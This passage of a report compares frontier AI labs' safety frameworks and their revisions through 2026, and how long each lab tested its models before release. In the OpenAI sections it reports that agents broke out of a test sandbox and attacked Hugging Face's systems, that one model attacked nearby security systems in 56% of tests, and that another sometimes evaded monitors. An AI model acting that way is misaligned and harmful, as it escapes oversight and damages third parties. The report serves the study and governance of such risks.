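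| Help well-resourced expert teams make far deadlier new weapons | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for expert teams, probably with security against state hackers |
| Sabotage the work of an AI company or government that relies on it | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that raises the odds of catastrophe |
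| Dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue security research, log all critical development work, and publish reports that outsiders review | Make strong arguments about users, insiders and the models themselves, with security against state hackers |

Anthropic commits only to what is in the middle column. It says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations in the last column on its own, although it expects to meet those for known weapons and for sabotage.

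The rewrite added two kinds of publication, one of which is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic publicly grades itself on. The goals aren't binding, but the company says it will try not to weaken one simply because it can't reach it. The roadmap has worked reasonably well so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. That month Anthropic also added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

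Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each one, it has to assess the overall danger from its public models and from any unreleased model used inside the company that poses significantly more risk. It also has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the danger. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

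Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. A highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their findings.

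The only two remaining promises to delay a model are in an appendix about competitors, and they apply only to highly capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon build such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is the situation it says it is preparing for.

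### One model under three versions

Suppose tests show that a model Anthropic is training has crossed a threshold, and the security required at that threshold is still six months away. For versions 1.0 and 2.2, the missing security in this example is the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic had already met that standard by version 3.0, so the nearest equivalent for that version is a model that dramatically speeds up AI research while security against state hackers is still six months away.

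Under version 1.0, Anthropic must stop training and immediately lock down access to the weights. Senior staff, including the chief executive, meet to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to delete. Training can't resume until the security is ready, so the pause lasts six months. Customers keep access to the older models.

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a quicker substitute for full ASL-3 security that gives the same level of assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. Anthropic can then keep the model, and perhaps sell it if the deployment safeguards are ready. If no substitute is good enough, it must delete the weights. Either way, it can't train an equally or more capable model until full ASL-3 security is in place, so further scaling stops for six months.

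Under version 3.0, Anthropic can continue training. It must publish an analysis of the model's risks when it releases the model, or within 30 days if it is using the model internally. It must also defend its decision in the next Risk Report, with outside review if it heavily redacts the public version. It has to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its rivals can make strong safety arguments. Otherwise, it can release the model in the second month if it explains why.

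The earlier pauses were less firm than this suggests. Under version 1.0 the board could have changed the rule during the six months, and under 2.2 Anthropic could have used the competitor clause. But it would have had to take a visible step to avoid stopping, whereas under 3.0 continuing is the default.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which corrected a misreading of 3.0 but added no new obligation. Version 3.2, on 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of any Risk Report and to veto the choice of reviewers.

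Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It lowered the damage the weapons had to be capable of causing from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to a level comparable to the pandemic's. It also raised the capability required of a model, from significantly helping an expert team to replacing one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit.

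Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, revised the threshold for AI research for the second time since February. Large speedups from AI tools would no longer count as dramatic acceleration if something else slowed the work so that overall progress was no faster than before. Anthropic argued that the existing trend might simply continue in that case, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

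Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised all staff with regular security clearance a complete copy of each Risk Report. Under 3.4, it must give complete copies to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic explained that some details were too sensitive to spread widely, "especially in light of the company's ongoing growth". It has rarely cited its own size openly as a reason to loosen a safety rule. The reason is sensible, since a secret is harder to keep among thousands of people, but the change also leaves a smaller share of staff able to notice if a report omits something important.

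### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that it can't make the world safe by being the only developer to stop. It says that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine in February 2026 that he didn't think it made sense to be bound by unilateral promises while competitors raced ahead, or that it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

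The company also argued that its tests were too inconclusive for the decisions that depended on them. Its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the result was ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in once models reached this stage, but politicians had become more interested in growth and competitiveness. It could have made ASL-4 easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

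Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he accepts that readers could easily have thought the RSP was binding. He also describes pressure to find that models hadn't crossed the next threshold. This is an argument for the change, because a company that doesn't have to stop when a test goes badly has less reason to want a good result.

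Critics object that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was starting to matter, and the dates support them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and that requirement. By the autumn, Anthropic was warning investors that it might soon meet its definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress. Under version 2.2, crossing a similar threshold would have required at least security against state hackers.

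Anthropic doesn't really dispute the timing. It said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels" because it didn't think it could meet them alone. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals pulled ahead, had not yet arisen. The disagreement is about whether a company should withdraw a promise once it expects the promise to be harmful, or keep it until the harm becomes clear. Anthropic already had a competitor clause for a race against careless rivals. If it had waited and then used the clause, it would have had to identify the danger publicly and lobby the government about it.

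The most careful defence of the rewrite comes from outside the company, in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, which in its own view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something in return. Williams and Freund prefer the last option, and think it is better to be honest about limits than to leave a promise in the policy that the company won't fulfil.

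They count several gains. Risk Reports cover models inside the company, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them, and explain Anthropic's decisions to proceed in a more structured way than any other frontier developer did. Anthropic didn't weaken any protection already in use, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost.

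But Williams and Freund also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Others would have believed the warning sent by a real pause because pausing would have required a sacrifice, and an admission of high risk in a report won't get the same attention. They worry that other companies will take the rewrite as permission to weaken their own frameworks, some of which already had looser terms. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. With little sacrifice, it could have promised more, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models.

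Their overall view is mildly positive, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Someone who had believed the promise to pause could reasonably consider its loss much more serious. The new reports can show the public that a model is dangerous, but they don't require anyone to act on that danger.

The rewrite may also have put the RSP largely outside the scope of California's SB 53. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If it broke a promise that appears only in the RSP, the state attorney general would probably have a weaker case.

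### Kept, late, rewritten or broken

Most of the changes are rewrites, and none is a clear breach on the public record.

| Promise | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apply ASL-3 safeguards when a model may need them | Anthropic applied them in May 2025, days after narrowing the security standard | Kept, to a lower standard |
| Test every three months | One round was three days late in 2024, and the interval then became six months | Met late, then rewritten |
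| Define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Anthropic set some thresholds but not the safeguards, and withdrew the promise in March 2025 | Partly met, then rewritten |
| Plan finances for a pause | Gone by May 2025 | Rewritten |
| Not use rivals' risks as an excuse | The competitor clause replaced this in the second version | Rewritten |
| Make a positive safety case once a model can do a junior researcher's job | Removed in February 2026, though Anthropic had just published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Rewritten |
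| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Removed in February 2026, except in two competitive situations | Rewritten |
| Show complete Risk Reports to all cleared staff | Limited in July 2026 to at least 200 people | Rewritten |
| Seek outside review of Risk Reports | The trust gained the power to demand it in April 2026 | Strengthened |

Anthropic's record fits the argument that companies keep promises they can afford and rewrite expensive ones. Anthropic says it met ASL-3 at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and it abandoned the higher levels before it had fully defined them. But some of those levels might have been impossible to meet however much the company spent, so this doesn't show that revenue drove the decision.

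### A delay without a duty

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, although it had dropped its pause commitment nine months earlier (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the delay would last six weeks and was meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei said he could extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

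At the third quarter's rate of revenue, Anthropic could lose at most about $7.8 billion in sales during the six-week delay. Its shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish a lab for delaying a release. Nolan also notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety researchers, so Anthropic needed to repair its reputation as well as secure the model.

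Amodei has not gone back to the old promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the industry to slow down and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei, 2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

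The July version of the RSP didn't clearly require the delay unless Anthropic had concluded that it was well ahead with a highly capable model. The delay applies to general release, whereas a pause under version 1.0 could have stopped training too. In 2023 Anthropic had tied the end of a pause to a published set of safeguards, but this delay ends when Amodei is satisfied.

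## Policy texts: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic did, though both also added some stricter rules. Meta and xAI published their first frameworks that year. OpenAI's framework has been tested hardest of the four, because in September 2026 the company released a model it had rated at the top of its own scale for cybersecurity.

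### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023): cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people. It would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if every score with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if every such score was high or lower.

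Suppose a new model scored high for cyberattacks. OpenAI would train it to refuse dangerous requests, add filters and run the same tests again. If the model now scored medium, OpenAI could release it. If it still scored high, OpenAI could keep working on it but not release it.

OpenAI promised to look for the worst case by testing versions of a model that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. It would repeat the tests throughout training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. It also promised monthly reports to its leaders and board, independent audits, and a safety drill at least once a year. The drills were partly meant to test how the company would respond to an emergency under "the pressures of our business or our culture".

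### The risks OpenAI dropped, added and redefined

OpenAI replaced this text on 15 April 2025, when its models were getting close to the high level for biology. METR quotes the company's finding that its deep research tool, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic's later rewrite came at a similar point, but OpenAI's old rule would still have let it release a model at the high level if safeguards brought the model's score down to medium.

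OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work, and kept High and Critical. These levels now describe what a model can do, rather than how much risk is left once safeguards are in place. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model before release. For a Critical model, it must also do so during development.

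| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical if a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in all software | Critical if it can do so in many well-protected, critical systems |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High if a model helped an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training create a known one | High only if it helps someone with basic training create a known threat |
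| AI research | Critical if a model could do AI research by itself, such as finding a way to double compute efficiency | Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast for several months |
| Self-replication | Critical if a model could survive and copy itself with little help | For further study |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | For further study |
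| Persuasion | Tracked | Left to other company policies |

The cybersecurity threshold became easier to reach, which makes the policy stricter. Both versions also count a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The biology threshold became looser in one way and stricter in another. OpenAI removed the criterion about helping experts from the High level, but it now compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the standard can't loosen just because other AI models have since made the same information easier to find.

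The threshold for AI research became much harder to reach. Under the 2023 text, one valuable discovery by a model working alone might have been enough to stop development. The 2025 text requires, for example, an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, made in about four weeks, with progress continuing at that pace for months. The difference may soon matter, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work.

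OpenAI (2025) said it would track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It removed nuclear weapons from the tracked risks because much of the expertise is classified and the materials are hard to get, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also added topics for study that the 2023 text had not listed separately, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. None of these topics has a threshold that would by itself delay a release, but they can affect what OpenAI requires of a model already rated High or Critical.

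OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions had to come from society as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that OpenAI had once defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. A model with that ability seems almost certain to do severe harm in the wrong hands.

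In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements, and this one covers harmful manipulation. The European Union's code of practice lists manipulation as a risk that companies must assess, so OpenAI probably covers the subject again because of the law, after dropping it voluntarily. The new document is also OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53. As with Anthropic's RSP, a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is therefore probably harder for the state to enforce.

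### Faster releases and lighter testing

Under its 2025 text, OpenAI promises to test fine-tuned models in fewer cases than before. It still tests a version that almost never refuses, using the best available tools, but adjusts the rest of its testing to the access it expects people to have. For example, it would fine-tune a model for the tests if it planned to release the weights. This makes sense for customers who can't retrain the model. However, someone who stole the weights could retrain it, so the tests might understate what a thief could do. OpenAI relies on its security to prevent such a theft.

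OpenAI also changed when it tests its models. It used to promise tests whenever effective compute doubled, but it now requires them mainly before a release, plus at a chosen point during development if it forecasts a severe risk. Automated tests come first, and OpenAI's safety advisers can then ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. One reason OpenAI gave was that it could now "develop and deploy better models more often than ever" and needed tests that could keep up.

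That is unusually direct evidence that a faster release schedule affected a safety policy. Still, tests that need few resources and run every time may catch more than more demanding ones that a company keeps postponing. OpenAI also weakened its promise of independent audits. It now works with outside evaluators if it thinks a release needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It gave the safety drills a lower priority, saying it preferred to test its safeguards continuously.

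Other parts of OpenAI's framework grew stronger. The company now has to report on a dangerous model's safeguards, covering how severe harm could happen, how well each protection works and what risk remains. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the framework also requires protection against the model misbehaving during large-scale internal use. The 2023 text required this kind of evidence only at the critical level. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the new text had "stronger requirements" for minimising risk.

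*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI never specifies how sure it has to be that its safeguards work. The framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean a one in a million chance of disaster or one in a hundred.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

OpenAI's 2023 framework had no clause about competitors. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

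For example, if a rival released a model that helped novices make biological weapons and had almost no filters, OpenAI could relax its own biology filters but not its cybersecurity ones. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. This is partly true, since a terrorist would use the other model. But a second model with weak filters would still give terrorists another option, and OpenAI would only have to be more careful than the least careful company.

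The conditions are about as strict as those in Anthropic's clause at the time. Rivals can also influence OpenAI less visibly, because its advisers consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when they decide whether ordinary safeguards are good enough. The text doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this affected their decision.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival already had, having previously ruled out anything above medium. This makes the change sound bigger than it was, because the old medium rating measured risk with safeguards in place, while the new Critical level describes what a model can do without them. Fortune also found that experts were divided and that several praised OpenAI for publishing the update.

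### Who can overrule OpenAI's safety advisers

Under both versions of OpenAI's policy, a panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, who normally has the final say, can act without the group. OpenAI wrote in both that the group could not "filibuster". OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and chair.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the policy doesn't guarantee any risk mitigation practices. The decision-making rules give this view some support, since OpenAI's leaders may accept "any residual risks" after hearing the panel's advice.

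Under either version, the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. In 2023 OpenAI promised to send the board the relevant documents unasked and to consult it about appointments to the panel. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises the board's safety committee "visibility" and lets it ask for reports. The committee's power to stop a release comes from two other sources: OpenAI's September 2024 announcement that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, and the 2025 agreement with California, which lets the committee halt one.

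### GPT-6 Astra: the first Critical model

In the summer of 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 framework did not clearly cover this danger, because it required protection against misbehaviour by a model rated High in cybersecurity during large-scale internal use, and a test may not count as internal use. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

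Another unreleased model, Astra, was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser after the browser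 opened a single file, and it gained full control of a well-protected operating system starting from an ordinary user's account.

One example in OpenAI's 2023 policy matches this situation almost exactly. Staff forecast that a model will reach the critical level for cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until safeguards can keep its score at high or below. Under that policy, OpenAI would have had to stop training Astra by 7 August at the latest, except for work to make the model safer.

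OpenAI would then have had to lower Astra's score to medium before releasing it. A model rated medium could save skilled attackers more than half their time on important tasks but could not attack well-protected targets by itself. Restricting the most dangerous abilities to trusted users could have counted as a safeguard.

The 2023 threshold, however, referred to flaws in all software, so Astra might have scored only "high". It might still have scored "critical" under the alternative definition, which concerned planning new attacks. With a "high" score, OpenAI could have kept developing it, but the same limit on release would have applied.

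Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI lists this under safeguard "guidelines", but elsewhere in the framework it requires safeguards during development. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. After the warning about Astra, it also paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, as was a significant amount of other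 work on Astra. Smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI reported that these steps brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But it did not halt all development of Astra when it first suspected that the model was Critical. It could argue that the rating was still provisional, and that work which met the new controls was already safe enough to continue. The text does not specify what a Critical standard must include, so OpenAI set the standard itself and decided within four weeks that it had met it.

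OpenAI also didn't update the framework before the release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, said that OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to update the framework first, so the delay was not a clear breach. It did keep its promise to put safeguards in place before release, if one accepts its judgment that they were sufficient.

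Outsiders can check that judgment only in part. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Filters and account monitoring might have stopped the requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

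OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI points out that these tests deliberately pushed the model to misbehave, but monitoring, one of the company's main safeguards, had become less reliable as the danger increased.

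Nobody can tell whether Astra would have passed the 2023 test for release. In 2025, OpenAI stopped rerunning its capability tests on models with safeguards, calling the method "flawed" and choosing to assess each safeguard separately. There is a good reason for the change, since a model that refuses a tester's questions might still help someone who finds a way around the refusals. But the change also removed the single score that could block a release.

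The experience seems to have made OpenAI's leaders more supportive of shared rules. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted frameworks like OpenAI's to become mandatory, with outside enforcement.

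In November OpenAI proposed that all developers be required to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability. It argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not specify the first level or the evidence a lab would need to pass it.

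### Google DeepMind: more risks, softer wording on pausing

Google DeepMind built its framework around Critical Capability Levels, its term for capability thresholds. The first version, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model approached a threshold before the protections were ready, the company would pause or use other protocols to keep the model from crossing it without them.

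In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind extended the biology threshold to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and added a section on models that might deceive people and undermine human control. The new version also recommended a security level for each threshold and required a written safety argument before the general release of a model that had reached a threshold.

Google DeepMind's wording on pauses became weaker in version 2.0 of its policy. In 2024, the company had to choose between stopping and an alternative that would keep the model below the threshold. Now, when a test raises an alarm, the company writes a response plan, which may include pausing development or release if the available protections aren't good enough.

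Google DeepMind also added a competitor clause to version 2.0 of its framework. It described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It argued that certain protections do little for society unless every developer uses them. This is reasonable for security, since protecting one company's model weights achieves less if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another. But the clause is looser than OpenAI's, because it doesn't require Google DeepMind to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model, announce that it is relaxing its rules or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

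In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its own. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. The labs therefore disagreed about whether a frontier safety framework should cover this risk.

Version 3.0 also covers more of what happens before release. Google DeepMind now reviews the safety argument for a model that can greatly speed up AI research before using it widely inside the company. This matters because such a model could affect its successors, or misbehave, even if no customer used it. The company said the revision drew on its experience with earlier versions and on work with outside experts.

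Some of the new thresholds are hard for outsiders to apply. METR quotes the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if its help to attackers with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Two careful evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model meets that threshold.

### Meta and xAI

Meta published its framework in February 2025, shortly before the Seoul deadline. Of the four companies' policies, it has the firmest wording on pauses. METR quotes Meta as promising that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company can't reduce the danger. If a model reaches the high threshold, Meta keeps it inside the company until it has lowered the risk. The promise to stop was still in the version that METR compared in December 2025.

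Meta limits the promise by defining the threshold narrowly. A model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's listed threat scenarios. If a rival's model can do the same thing, Meta could argue that its own model enables nothing unique. The word "uniquely" might therefore work like a competitor clause, but without any duty to announce that Meta is relying on it. The scenarios also cover only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, leaving out models that escape human control or speed up AI research. Meta presented the framework as a way to keep sharing powerful models openly while guarding against the most serious misuse.

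xAI met the Seoul deadline only with a draft, which applied to future models that it had not yet begun to develop. It promised a revised version within three months and published one in August 2025, more than three months late. The final text does apply to xAI's current models, which is a clear improvement.

The company's framework is still thinner than the others. METR's comparison shows that it lacked a condition for halting development, a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in tests, and a schedule for testing. It describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", wording that does not commit the company to using them.

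xAI does use more numbers than most developers. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons. Its standard for the risk of losing control was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can run that test, so an outsider could check this promise more easily than Google DeepMind's threshold for severe harm. But a model that lies 49% of the time would pass, and honesty on one test reveals little about whether people could control a much more capable system.

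### The wording side by side

OpenAI's 2025 wording still applied when it released Astra. A dash marks a missing entry.

| Company | First wording on pausing | Wording in December 2025 | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develop a model further only if its risk with safeguards is high or lower (2023) | Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, but must announce this and stay more protective |
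| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold or use other protocols (2024) | A response plan may include a pause | Its own adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| Meta | Stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk (2025) | The same | No separate clause, but a model must "uniquely enable" a threat to count |
| xAI | A draft for future models only (2025) | Conditions for halting a release but not development | — |

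## Release records: how long models were tested and what was published

The labs' frameworks set thresholds and safeguards but no minimum testing time, so a company can sharply cut the time it spends testing a model without changing its policy. In April 2025, people involved in OpenAI's testing said the company was doing this. Readers can check part of their account against release dates, system cards and outside testers' reports.

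### What OpenAI's testers described

Cristina Criddle reported their account in the Financial Times on 11 April 2025 (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*), five days before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. Goldbach (2025) reproduces the text in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

Eight people who knew OpenAI's testing processes told Criddle that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate the newest models, and that some o3 testers had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. The eight also thought the tests had become less thorough. One o3 tester said that people at OpenAI wanted the model out faster because demand had grown, and called this "reckless".

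The article doesn't name the eight or say how many worked for OpenAI. Testers know how long they had with a model, but may not know what other teams or automated systems were checking at the same time. The comparison is also uneven, because six months was the length of GPT-4's testing as a whole, while "less than a week" was the time some o3 testers got. Still, a person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. A tester with less than a week would have needed much better methods to find them.

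The article also reported that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends, and then released a later version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. It confirmed the practice in its system card for o3-mini, a smaller model, which lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions evaluated. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests for o1 only on earlier versions, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio as *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC that the later changes to o1 were too small to make it much more capable, but accepted that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly.

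The most serious complaint was about tests of models fine-tuned for misuse, which OpenAI had promised in its 2023 framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run only limited tests of this kind, using an older, weaker model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI's o3-mini report mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving one biological task, but that OpenAI gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed method for these tests and that its approach was the best available.

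That promise still applied when OpenAI released o1 and o3-mini, and on this evidence the company only partly kept it. On 15 April 2025, four days after the article and the day before o3 came out, OpenAI replaced the framework with one that promised tests of fine-tuned models in fewer cases.

OpenAI did not deny that testing had become quicker, which it attributed to automated tests and other efficiencies. It said it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had also put more staff and computing power into safety testing and was paying for more outside experts.

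METR supported part of the testers' account under its own name. It wrote that it had less time with o3 than with earlier models and couldn't see the model's internal reasoning, so it couldn't robustly assess what o3 could do.

OpenAI had begun cutting testing time before o3. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for the most serious risks into about a week that May. One person told the paper that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, a remark repeated in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. An OpenAI employee who worked on the tests said the week had been enough to finish them, but admitted the timing was tight.

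### Testing times and system cards since GPT-4

The months for most of the 2026 models below come from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which catalogues 28 models that have cards. The date for GPT-5.6 comes from *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), and the October entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A dash means the information is missing, and "published" means a card was published but its exact timing is unclear.

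| Model | Released | Reported testing | Outside testers | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | About six months | More than 50 experts | On release |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | About a week for the gravest risks | More than 100 people, plus METR and Apollo Research | About 12 weeks late |
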